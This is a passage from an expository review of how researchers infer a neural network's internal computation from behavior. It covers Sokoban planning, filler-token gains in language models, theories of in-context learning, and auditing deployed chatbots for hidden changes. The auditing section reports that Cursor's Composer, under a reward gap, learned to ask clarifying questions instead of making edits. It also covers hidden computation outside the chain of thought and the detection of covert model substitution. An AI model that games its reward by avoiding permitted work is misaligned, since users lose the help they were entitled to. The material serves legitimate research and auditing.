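The same paper cites the 4.7% gain from extra time, and its account of the algorithm may explain it. Paths grow by only a few squares each time the network runs through its layers, so a long route needs more runs. This would also explain why extra time helped on levels with long solutions and why the benefit was not clearly related to the amount of work A\* does, which depends on the number of alternatives as well as the length of the route.

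Guez and colleagues were therefore right to infer from behavior that the network builds a plan over many steps, but their test could not have shown that paths grow from both ends, that obstacles erase them backward, or that the choice between routes is partly a race.

### Gains without search

Extra thinking time can also help a slow circuit that never searches. For example, in a maze without loops, a network could repeatedly mark every square that has only one unmarked neighbor, except the start and the exit. The marks would spread along every dead end until only the route from start to exit was unmarked. A dead end ten squares deep would take ten steps to fill. This network never generates routes and compares them, but it does better with more time and gains most on mazes with deep dead ends, as a searcher would. Training might even teach it to pace to gain time.

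The Sokoban network does something similar when negative values spread back from an obstacle. The main reason to say that it also searches is that paths compete within it, which researchers could see only by examining the network's internals.

Waiting can also help for a reason unrelated to the problem. A recurrent network typically starts each level with an empty hidden state, and the state may need a few steps to reach its normal range of values. With black-box access, a tester could make the agent wait on a different level and then switch to the real one. If this helped as much as waiting on the real level, the network would not have been using the time to work on the problem. The corridor levels are evidence against this explanation for the Sokoban agent, because writing part of the right plan into the network could replace the wait.

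### Search without gains

Failing the test is weak evidence against search. A feed-forward network with no memory computes its answer from scratch at every step, so waiting doesn't change its output if the board stays the same. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network of this type on Sokoban. A probe of its activations could predict moves 50 steps ahead with about 80% accuracy, which suggests that the network formed a long plan in a single pass. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs that another such network improves its plan from layer to layer, much as the recurrent network improves its plan over time.

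Extra layers can substitute for extra thinking time in recurrent networks too. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), a recurrent Sokoban agent with four layers starts with more complete plans than one with two layers, but the two-layer agent catches up within a few steps. If a network has enough layers to finish its plan before the first move, extra thinking time won't help.

Even a recurrent network that refines its plans may show almost no gain from extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues tested one with a single layer that runs nine times per move. Its plans became more accurate during five steps of waiting, and changing those plans altered its behavior. But it solved only 0.8% more medium levels after the wait, which a tester could easily dismiss as noise. A network with nine layers that each run once per move gained 5.3%.

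It is also hard to tell from behavior alone whether a chess network searches internally. Some networks play strongly without a search program, choosing each move in a single pass. Jenner and colleagues found evidence in 2024 that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, looks ahead, though a tester who saw only its moves might attribute them to learned patterns. As Bush and colleagues note, that work did not investigate whether the network can plan more generally. Showing such a network the same position for longer would not help determine whether it searches, because its depth is fixed.

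### Language models with filler text

Transformers that generate text also have a fixed number of layers, but a tester can give them more computation by adding text, because they run through all their layers for each token (a short piece of text) they read or write. Normally a model can use extra tokens to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought. To test for hidden computation, researchers have the model answer without writing out its reasoning, but put filler between the question and the answer, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300.

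Waiting in Sokoban gives a recurrent agent room for a longer series of steps in which each depends on the last. Filler only gives a model room for more computation in parallel, which could help it examine several candidates at once. In a model with 60 layers, for example, each layer can use results from earlier layers at any earlier token, so a chain of dependent steps can pass through the filler, but it still cannot be longer than 60 layers.

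According to *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), early tests found that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks with filler tokens than without them. The paper also showed that transformers can do as well with filler tokens as with written reasoning on certain tasks, so the lack of benefit in those two models does not reflect a limit on all transformers.

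Later models do benefit from extra tokens before answering. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, on 907 fairly easy competition problems. It answered 45.2% correctly when it had to respond immediately, 51.0% after filler that counted to 300, and 51.2% when the prompt stated the problem five times. Dots and meaningless Latin text worked about as well as counting. The earliest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, so the ability went unnoticed for some time.

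The effect depends heavily on the model and the task. On generated arithmetic problems, stating the problem ten times raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 68.3%, but filler lowered it to 31.8%. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), every type of filler helped Qwen3-235B count variables, but none helped it with arithmetic problems, where its accuracy was near zero. On four-digit multiplication, filler made of Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5%, while lists of animals or fruits lowered it from about 90% to almost zero. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that the best type and amount of filler also differ among smaller models.

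A list of fruits can't reduce the computation available to the model, so drops like these must have another cause. The paper on Qwen3 suggests that some filler shifts the model into a different mode of behavior. Gains could have the same cause if filler makes a prompt look more like one that calls for a careful answer. A reader raised this objection to Greenblatt's result. In follow-up tests, Opus 4.5 scored 50.4% when the prompt did not explain the filler and 51.1% when it described the filler numbers as distractors. The gain therefore doesn't depend on telling the model it has extra space to think, though the filler itself might still act as a cue.

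*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides better evidence that the filler adds computation. It tests two large models with public weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler placed before the question gave no gain, which suggests that the models use the extra tokens to work on the question. This control is equivalent to making the Sokoban agent wait in front of the wrong level.

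They also swapped part of the models' memory, which requires only access to the model's state. They ran a model on two questions that added the same number to different facts, then copied the stored context for the filler dots from the first run into the second. With 100 dots, the first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers in the second run, and became the model's actual answer 13% of the time. So the stored context for the dots contains information about the particular question, and the model uses it.

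White-box access showed what the models were computing. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall and add two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and their sum just before the answer. When the answer was wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing. On the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order as in a single pass without filler, but were spread over more tokens.

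These models gained a lot from extra computation on tasks that require no search. Finding two facts and adding them doesn't require comparing candidates, and neither does substituting one equation into the next. A tester who saw accuracy on the equations double with only dots before the answer could reasonably infer hidden computation, but that evidence wouldn't justify calling it search.

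## Comparing sequence models with candidate learning algorithms

In-context learning is a sequence model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input, without changing its weights. To find out how a model does this, a tester can list several procedures it might be following and write each one as an ideal predictor. The tester then gives the model and the predictors the same context and measures which predictor the model's outputs match most closely. Mikulik and colleagues compared models with a single candidate, the Bayes-optimal learner. With several candidates, the tester can concentrate on contexts where their predictions differ.

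### Recalling a chain or counting transitions

A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next item depend only on the present one. Suppose somebody trains a model on sequences of As and Bs from two chains. The sticky chain repeats the present letter with probability 0.8, and the alternating chain repeats it with probability 0.2. At least two procedures would predict these sequences well:

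- A memorizing predictor stores both chains. It works out how probable each chain is, given the context, and averages their predictions with those weights.
- A generalizing predictor stores no chains. It counts how often each letter has followed each other letter in the context, adds 1 to every count, and predicts in proportion.

The context A A A A B, for example, has three repeats and one change. The sticky chain produces these transitions with probability $0.8^3 \times 0.2 = 0.1024$ and the alternating chain with probability $0.2^3 \times 0.8 = 0.0064$, so the odds are 16 to 1 in favor of the sticky chain. The memorizing predictor therefore gives another B a probability of $\tfrac{16}{17}(0.8) + \tfrac{1}{17}(0.2) = 0.76$. The generalizing predictor gives it 0.5, because nothing has yet followed a B in this context.

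Longer contexts produce different comparisons. In the last two rows here, each letter is the present one 50 times:

| Context | Memorizing: chance of a repeat | Generalizing: chance of a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A A A A B | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 100 transitions, 80 of them repeats | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| 100 transitions, 60 of them repeats | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A tester who used only long sequences from the sticky chain could not tell the two predictors apart. Short sequences from a training chain separate them, because the memorizing predictor needs less evidence. Long sequences from an unfamiliar chain, such as one that repeats 60% of the time, also separate them, because the memorizing predictor can only choose between the chains it has stored. Among the drone controllers, the memorizing predictor resembles the switcher and the generalizing predictor resembles the estimator.

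### A weighted mixture of two predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, made this comparison throughout the training of small transformers. They drew between 4 and 4,096 tasks from a much larger family and trained each transformer only on those tasks. They used three settings:

- Each task is an urn with its own mix of ball types, and the model predicts the next ball.
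- Each task is a noisy linear rule, and the model predicts the output for a new input after seeing example pairs.
- The context lists items with labels, and the model labels a noisy copy of one of them.

In each setting, the memorizing predictor $M$ averages over the training tasks, and the generalizing predictor $G$ averages over the whole task family. For example, if there are eight types of ball and one type has come up three times in ten draws, $G$ gives that type a probability of $(3+1)/(10+8) \approx 0.22$.

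To place a model $h$ between the two, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated a relative distance,

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{d(h,G) - d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right),$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. The result is 0 for a model that matches $G$ and 1 for one that matches $M$. Models with few training tasks ended up close to $M$, and models with many stayed close to $G$. In between, models first behaved like $G$ and later like $M$, a pattern that earlier researchers had named transient generalization.

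They then tried to predict the model's outputs with a mixture of the two predictors, $pM + (1-p)G$. They set the odds in favor of $M$ with the formula

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \ln 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\big).$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps, and $\Delta L$ is how much smaller $M$'s average error is than $G$'s on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ measure the complexity of the two predictors. The researchers estimated them by compressing each predictor's code and data and taking the size of the smallest file. A memorizing predictor has to store every task, so its complexity counts against it at first, but its better fit to the training tasks outweighs this as training goes on.

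The formula has three adjustable numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The researchers fitted them on 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and kept the rest for checking. They repeated this for 72 combinations of network width, context length and task size. On average, the mixture accounted for 97% of the variation in the regression models' predictions and agreed with the classification models 92% of the time. For urns, the rank correlation was 0.97. The formula also correctly predicted that the switch from $G$ to $M$ would come disproportionately later as the number of tasks grew, although the last two switches observed departed from the predicted times.

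This is a very good fit for three numbers, and the researchers obtained it without looking at the weights. But they needed the list of training tasks to construct $M$, and they also had copies of each model saved throughout its training. A tester with only black-box access to someone else's model has neither the task list nor the saved copies.

A good fit also doesn't show that a network contains two predictors and a weight for each. After A A A A B, an equal mixture of the two gives another B a probability of 0.63, but so does a memorizing predictor that gives each transition about a third of its proper weight as evidence. Their predictions differ on the unfamiliar chain that repeats 60% of the time, where the mixture gives 0.70 and the memorizing predictor gives 0.80, so testing a network on such a chain could distinguish them. Wurgaft and colleagues model behavior only on sequences from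 the training tasks and name unfamiliar tasks as an important next step. They also say that their account does not cover how a network would combine the two solutions.

The relative distance can also be misleading. A model equally far from both predictors scores 0.5, whether it mixes them or does something unrelated. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also reported the absolute distances, and did not apply the formula to the earliest part of training, when neither predictor describes the model well.

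### Four phases in a small transformer

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, compared behavior with the network's internals. They trained transformers with two layers on sequences from $K$ Markov chains, each with ten possible states. Their four candidates differ in whether they memorize or generalize, and in whether they use the frequencies of single states or of neighboring pairs. The last column applies each candidate to the two-letter example, again adding 1 to every count:

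| Candidate | What it does | Chance of B after A A A A B |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Predicts each state in proportion to how often it has appeared | 0.29 |
| 1-Mem | Uses these frequencies to identify a stored chain | 0.50 |
| 2-Gen | Counts transitions | 0.50 |
| 2-Mem | Uses transitions to identify a stored chain | 0.76 |

(1-Mem gives 0.50 because A and B are equally common in both stored chains, so the frequencies cannot identify either.)

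Gibson and colleagues compared each network's predictions with those of the four candidate algorithms. Half of the test sequences came from the training chains and half from new ones. They found the same four phases that Park and colleagues described in 2024. Every network began by behaving like 1-Gen. With few training chains, it moved on to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. With more than about 94, it instead switched abruptly to 2-Gen, then later drifted to 2-Mem unless there were too many chains. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that above roughly 7,000 chains it would stay with 2-Gen indefinitely.

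Near the boundary, whether a network learned to count transitions depended on chance. In 64 training runs with 94 chains and different random starting weights, some networks learned to do so early, while others still had not after 50,000 training steps. So a tester who knows a network's design and training data may still not know which procedure it uses.

The researchers then looked inside the transformer and measured which positions each layer attended to. Attention is the operation that brings information from earlier positions to the present one. The first layer spread its attention over the whole sequence in the two phases that use single states, and concentrated on the previous state in the two that use pairs. The second layer picked out states that had followed earlier occurrences of the present state in 2-Gen, but averaged over the sequence in 2-Mem. When plotted against training time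 and number of chains, these measurements showed the same phases as the behavioral comparison.

With many chains, behavior was ambiguous because 1-Gen and 1-Mem both give nearly equal probabilities to all ten states, so a network can match both at once. The attention measurements are also alike in those two phases, but the circuits differ. The researchers traced the circuits by disabling one internal connection at a time and recording how much the predictions changed. The 1-Gen circuit makes almost no use of the current state, while the 1-Mem circuit combines it with the frequencies to retrieve a stored chain.

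The researchers also tested the 2-Mem circuit by intervention. Its second layer produces a summary of the sequence, called a task vector. When they inserted the vector from one chain's sequence while the network was reading a sequence from another chain, the network's predictions followed the first chain. This is strong evidence that the network identifies a chain and then applies what it has stored about that chain.

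### Two circuits that generalize equally well

Behavior was a good indicator of the circuit in these networks, but the same paper shows that it need not be. The ordinary transformers counted transitions with an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads what followed them. Gibson and colleagues also built a minimal network that cannot look up earlier occurrences. It encodes each pair of neighboring states, averages the codes into a task vector, and predicts from that vector and the current state.

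This is the design of the 2-Mem circuit. The minimal network memorized when there were few chains. With enough chains and a task vector of about 100 numbers or more, which can hold all $10 \times 10$ transition probabilities, its error approached that of 2-Gen on both familiar and new chains. A transformer forced to average in its second layer also went through all four phases if it was wide enough.

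A tester who finds that a network's outputs match 2-Gen therefore cannot conclude that the network has an induction head. But if the match holds on unfamiliar chains, the tester can conclude that the network is not just retrieving a stored chain, because its predictions follow transition probabilities that it could only have obtained from the context.

### The gradient-descent account

Around 2022, several researchers proposed that transformers learn in context by gradient descent. The proposal is attractive because a single attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent exactly.

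Suppose the context contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and the model must predict $y$ for a new input $x_q$. Start with a linear rule $y = Wx$ in which $W = 0$. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the rule to

$$W = \eta\sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}, \qquad \text{so the prediction is} \qquad Wx_q = \eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x_q).$$

An attention layer compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, then sums the values from those positions, weighted by the comparisons. A linear attention layer, which uses the comparisons without further processing, computes exactly this sum when the query is $x_q$, the keys are the $x_i$ and the values are the $y_i$. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, extended the construction to sequences, where each item is an input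 and the next item is its target, and allowed $W$ to start from nonzero values.

Take the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3, and $\eta = 0.1$. Different candidates then give different answers:

| Candidate | Prediction for an input of 3 |
|---|---|
| One step of gradient descent | 3.0 |
| Two steps | 4.5 |
| Least squares, which minimizes the squared error completely | 6.0 |
| Copying the target of the most similar example | 4.0 |

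Instead of storing $W$, the layer can keep the examples and compute a weighted sum of their targets when the new input arrives, much as the adaptive controller could recompute its gain from a log. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general equivalence. Under squared error, with fixed features and a linear output, adapting parameters to the context and implicitly routing inputs based on the context are both equivalent to one standard regression method. The layer's outputs can therefore be correctly described as those of a gradient-descent learner, but they can equally well be described as weighted sums of stored targets.

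A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) pointed out that it was unclear whether training would find them. Von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next item in sequences from simulated physical systems. The evidence is very strong for a single layer of linear attention, because the trained weights had the predicted pattern and one gradient step with a suitable learning rate and starting rule reproduced the outputs.

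The evidence for deeper networks is less direct. Linear probes predicted the next item more accurately from later layers and with longer contexts, as one would expect if each layer improved an internal rule. In standard transformers with three and seven attention layers, the error also fell with context length almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of a proposed algorithm. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to perform well, not to imitate the transformers, so the agreement is more impressive than a fitted curve would be.

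This algorithm differs from plain gradient descent because it uses its layers to rescale the inputs so that a single gradient step lands close to the least-squares answer. Some rival algorithms are faster, including the second-order type named in the title of *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023). Two predictors with equal error can also make different predictions. For example, one that is always 1 too high has the same squared error as one that is always 1 too low.

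It can be more informative to find that a trained model and a candidate algorithm make the same mistake than that both succeed. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained models a regression task as a sequence of alternating inputs and targets. The models had learned to pair every item with the next, so they also paired each target with the following, unrelated input. This made their predictions worse than those of ordinary least squares, and their error temporarily rose as they saw more examples. A least-squares learner that made the same false pairings showed the same temporary rise.

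### Objections from language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that this line of work is weak evidence about real language models. Earlier experiments had trained transformers on the same type of problem they were later given in context, whereas language models train on ordinary text. Von Oswald and colleagues partly avoided this by training on next-item prediction, but still on simulated data. The construction also requires more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, and the matrices in the language model LLaMA-7B had far fewer near-zero entries. The sparsity objection is weak, since different weights can compute the same function.

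Shen and colleagues' main behavioral objection is that the order of examples affects the model's predictions. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples adds up their contributions, so order makes no difference. The researchers gave LLaMA-7B eight labeled news articles in ten different orders, followed by a new article to classify, and its predictions varied considerably. The model therefore can't be running gradient descent on the whole set, at least not exactly.

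Gradient descent that processes one example at a time depends on the order of the examples. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 5) and a learning rate of 0.1, it reaches $W = 1.12$ in that order and 1.10 in reverse. A single step on both pairs together gives 1.20 in either order. Shen and colleagues tested two order-dependent variants of gradient descent and found that the language model was much more sensitive to order than either. This makes those two variants unlikely candidates, but it does not exclude a gradient-based procedure that weights some positions in the context more than others.

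The researchers also updated the model's weights on the same examples and compared the results with in-context learning. With eight news articles, the updated model classified 42% of new ones correctly. It needed 512 to reach 69%, which was comparable to in-context learning with far fewer. This is good evidence against the claim that in-context learning amounts to retraining the model on its examples. It is weaker evidence against the idea that in-context learning uses gradient descent on a small rule held in the activations, because the researchers imitated that by updating only part of one layer and could not try every possible part.

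The answer to this dispute depends on the model. Small linear-attention networks trained on linear problems do learn to implement a gradient step. For language models, Shen and colleagues left the equivalence as an "open hypothesis", and none of the later studies covered here establishes it. By 2025, as Wurgaft and colleagues describe, researchers had begun to argue that in-context learning comprises several strategies that appear under different conditions.

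### The martingale test

Another tradition holds that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian. This can be tested without choosing a particular prior, because a large class of Bayesian learners shares certain properties. Suppose the order of the data carries no information, as with repeated flips of the same coin. A Bayesian learner that treats the data this way must give the next flip the same probability of heads as any later flip, if it has seen no further data:

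$$P(z_{n+1} = \text{heads} \mid z_1,\dots,z_n) = P(z_{n+k} = \text{heads} \mid z_1,\dots,z_n).$$

The Bayes-optimal coin learner described earlier, which predicts heads with probability $(h+1)/(n+2)$, has the martingale property, meaning that imagining further flips does not change its prediction on average. After two heads in three flips, it predicts 3/5. If the next flip is heads, its prediction rises to 4/6, and if tails, it falls to 3/6. Weighted by the learner's own probabilities, the average is $\tfrac35 \cdot \tfrac46 + \tfrac25 \cdot \tfrac36 = \tfrac35$, the same as before the flip. Chen and colleagues used a test of this kind on slot-machine tasks.

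A learner can pass the expected-change test without treating the flips as interchangeable. For example, a learner might move its probability of heads a tenth of the way toward 1 after heads and toward 0 after tails. Its expected change under its own predictions is always zero, so it passes. But if it starts at 0.5, it ends at 0.495 after heads then tails and at 0.505 after tails then heads. It therefore fails the order test, which is why a tester should run both.

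In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) applied the martingale test to six language models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model a record of data, had it generate many continuations, and checked whether the averages stayed constant. They also checked a related condition on how successive items vary together. For comparison, they ran the same calculations on a Bayesian learner.

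Given a record of 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were much more common when the models generated 100 flips. Every model tested on numbers drawn from a bell curve clearly failed, except GPT-3.5, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a simple medical task written in words. In a separate test with a fair coin, the uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with extra data than a Bayesian learner's would.

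Failures over long continuations are hard to interpret because even a small chance of error at each step adds up, so failures over short continuations are better evidence. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, perhaps by generating something that isn't a coin flip, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues make the same general point, and for this reason they kept most continuations short and removed outliers.

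Falck and colleagues concluded that they had falsified the Bayesian hypothesis, but they falsified only the version in which the model treats the data as interchangeable. A Bayesian learner that expects a coin's bias to drift back toward one half would also fail their test, because it gives distant flips a probability closer to one half than it gives the next flip. A language model trained on many kinds of lists might reasonably predict that a pattern will change.

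Wurgaft and colleagues argue that the useful question is under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. They cautiously conclude that it is approximately Bayesian if one allows for a preference for simple solutions and inefficient use of training data. Their evidence comes from small transformers trained on artificial tasks, so it does not contradict the failures of the language models, all of which date from 2023 or earlier. The exact version of the Bayesian account has lost support, and whether the approximate version holds depends on how much deviation one accepts.

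### Choosing the candidates and the inputs

The order and martingale tests can reject a whole class of learners, but they don't identify what the model is doing instead. To find that out, a tester has to compare the model with candidate algorithms, and the closest candidate may still be wrong. Suppose a model predicts each letter from the two before it by counting triples. In the context A A B A A B A A, an A has followed an A three times and a B has followed an A twice, so the transition counter gives B a probability of $3/7 = 0.43$. The pair A A has been followed by B both times, so the model gives B a probability of 0.75. On long sequences from ordinary Markov chains, where each letter depends only on the one before it, the two would agree almost perfectly, and a tester who hadn't thought of counting triples would report an excellent match with the transition counter.

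Comparing sequence models with candidate learning algorithms depends on a short list of candidates, which are mostly algorithms researchers already know how to write down. Biologists also relied on a short list to distinguish feedback from feed-forward circuits, but their list came from a theorem.

The choice of inputs matters as much as the list of candidate algorithms. In the regression example, one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.2 would give 6, the same answer as least squares. Suppose instead that the inputs have two orthogonal components whose squares sum to 5 and 1 over the context. One step at that rate recovers all of the first component's weight but only a fifth of the second's. The two methods then give clearly different predictions for a new input that is nonzero only in the second component. As with persistent excitation, the data must vary in directions that distinguish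 the candidates.

Von Oswald and colleagues varied the number of components to distinguish least squares from an induction head, which predicts from the most similar past examples. Similar examples become rare as the number of components grows, so the induction head's predictions got worse even when the context grew in proportion. Least squares was hardly affected, and the trained transformers behaved more like least squares than like the induction head.

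A model's behavior can match different candidate algorithms at different points in a sequence. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained transformers on sequences that switch between several simulated systems, with a label at each switch identifying the next system. One hypothesis was that the model uses the label to recall the system. The other was that it ignores the label and infers the system from the latest observation. Neither hypothesis alone explained the model's behavior. The model used the label for its first prediction after a switch, when it had no other information about which system came next, and mostly relied on observations after that.

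The researchers removed connections and found separate circuits for the first and second predictions. The ability to continue a sequence also appeared earlier in training than the ability to resume one from its label. Each resumed segment in their main test had ten observations, so averaging over the whole segment would give the label-based mechanism only a tenth of the weight, and a tester could easily miss it.

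## Testing a deployed language model from outside

Researchers who compare small transformers with candidate algorithms run the models themselves, so they know that only the context changes between tests. Someone testing a commercial chatbot does not know this, because the provider runs the model inside a larger service and can change either one without notice.

Suppose a tester gives a chatbot similar logic puzzles over several days, and it gets better at them. In-context learning could explain the improvement, but so could several other parts of the service:

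| Part of the service | How it can look like adaptation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Stored user memory, which adds notes from earlier conversations to new ones | Improvement carries over to new conversations | Turn memory off, or use a new account for each conversation |
| Retrieval, which searches documents or the web and adds the results to the context | Answers improve once the search finds useful text | Turn search off and use newly invented puzzles |
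| Hidden system prompt, which holds the provider's instructions to the model | Behavior shifts when the provider edits the prompt | Repeat a fixed battery of questions in fresh sessions |
| Routing, which sends requests to different models or servers | A long conversation moves to a stronger model | Alternate between accounts whose conversations match in length and difficulty |
| Silent weight updates | Performance rises from one day to the next | Repeat the fixed battery, and test accounts that have had no practice |

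Interleaving accounts controls for several of these at once. The tester gives half of the accounts ten related puzzles and the other half ten unrelated ones. Every account then gets the same final puzzle, with the two groups taking turns throughout the day. Suppose these are the success rates:

| Day | After related puzzles | After unrelated puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 70% | 50% |
| Tuesday | 80% | 60% |

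The service improved overnight, raising scores by 10 points for both practiced and unpracticed accounts, so practice added 20 points on both days. A tester who compared Monday's unpracticed accounts with Tuesday's practiced ones would have attributed all 30 points of difference to practice.

### Changes that users mistook for something else

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a 2025 bug that sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long contexts. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests. Routing was "sticky", so if the wrong server handled one message, it would probably handle the next ones too. Some users got poor answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports conflicted.

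Sticky routing also means that ten answers from one conversation may amount to only one observation, so the tester should count conversations instead of answers. If each message independently had a 16% chance of going to the wrong server, only 17% of ten-message conversations would avoid that server entirely. If routing were completely sticky, 84% would avoid it, and the other 16% would have every message sent to it.

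In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic attributed part of the problem to a bug, in an explanation quoted by Willison (2026). When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's older thinking once, but it cleared it again on every later turn. This made Claude seem forgetful, although the model itself had not changed. A tester who left a session idle and then repeated an earlier request, as in the test of a controller after a long quiet stretch, could easily have concluded that the model's own memory fades. Sending the same conversation through Anthropic's programming interface (API) would have been a good control, since The Decoder reports that the problems did not affect the API.

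Anthropic had also lowered the default reasoning effort and edited the system prompt. Anthropic found that the combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline because each change reached different users at different times. According to InfoQ (2026), the company's test suite was too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the prompt changes. Detecting a small drop with ordinary questions takes a large sample. If accuracy falls from 80% to 77% and the tester draws new questions each time, they need about 2,900 questions before the change and 2,900 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

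Some providers retrain a deployed model on data from its use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects users' reactions, converts them into rewards, updates the weights, tests the new version and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so ten trials spread over a day could involve several versions of the model.

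Composer's learning from experience is not internal adaptation, because its weights change. At one point the reward did not penalize Composer for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A user might have thought the model had grown cautious while working on their project, but it would have been just as cautious with a new account.

### Checking for a changed model

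A fixed battery can be cheap to run if its questions are sensitive enough. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent services the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. The services also returned log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly between identical requests, partly because servers process several users' requests together, so the researchers averaged each token's value over several requests and used a permutation test to compare the averages from two periods.

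Suppose a token's log probability is −1.0, −1.1 and −0.9 in three early requests, and −1.4, −1.5 and −1.3 in three later ones. The averages differ by 0.4. There are 20 ways to split six readings into two groups of three, and only two give a difference this large, so the probability of getting it by chance is 10%. If each group had ten readings and the groups still did not overlap, the probability would be about 1 in 90,000.

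In controlled tests, this method could detect a single step of further training. The researchers then checked 189 live endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a model) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They had asked providers about earlier suspected changes, but none gave details, though one said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new software or hardware, but this hardly matters for studying adaptation, because either kind of change would spoil a comparison between early and late trials. A more serious limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned log probabilities.

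Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to use output tokens alone. They look for "border inputs", which are prompts for which two tokens tie as the most likely reply. If the scores of two tokens differ by $\Delta$, the odds between them are

$$e^{\Delta/T},$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Suppose $T = 0.01$. With an exact tie, the model picks each token half the time. If an update raises one score by just 0.05, the odds become $e^5$, or about 148 to 1, and one of the two replies almost disappears. If one token had already led by 1, the model would have given the same reply before and after the update. Like the best inputs for comparing two controllers, border inputs make a small difference between models easy to see.

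The researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, usually with five border inputs and only three samples of each per day. They found eight lasting changes. In one case, the provider had redirected requests for one model to an entirely different one, as its public log confirms.

A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this case, where the main difficulty is that honest providers run the same model with different temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repetition. The test therefore has to allow for every honest configuration, much as a proof of learning has to rule out every controller that does not learn. It requires a local copy of the advertised model, which calculates how surprising each response is:

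$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise of token $t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability), and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of that surprise under the model's own predicted distribution. The test uses the temperature that brings the average $z$ closest to zero, which corrects for most differences that affect all responses alike. It then counts the responses with $z$ still above 3.

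With 200 requests, this test raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. When another model answered 10% of requests, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one setting, where the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, the test almost never detected the substitution. Nobody outside the provider can use this test on a model with secret weights.

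The model can also change partway through an experiment. *You've Changed* (2025) simulates this by mixing text from two models in different proportions, then checks whether a statistical comparison of the texts' features detects the mixture. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognize test questions and use the advertised model only for those. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary use.

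### Resetting the memory

A chatbot's memory is easier to change during a test than a robot's. Akkaya and colleagues needed state access to wipe their robot hand's memory, but any chatbot user can clear the context by starting a new conversation. If the service lets users supply the whole conversation, they can also replace the memory, for example by deleting one earlier puzzle or inserting a transcript from another account.

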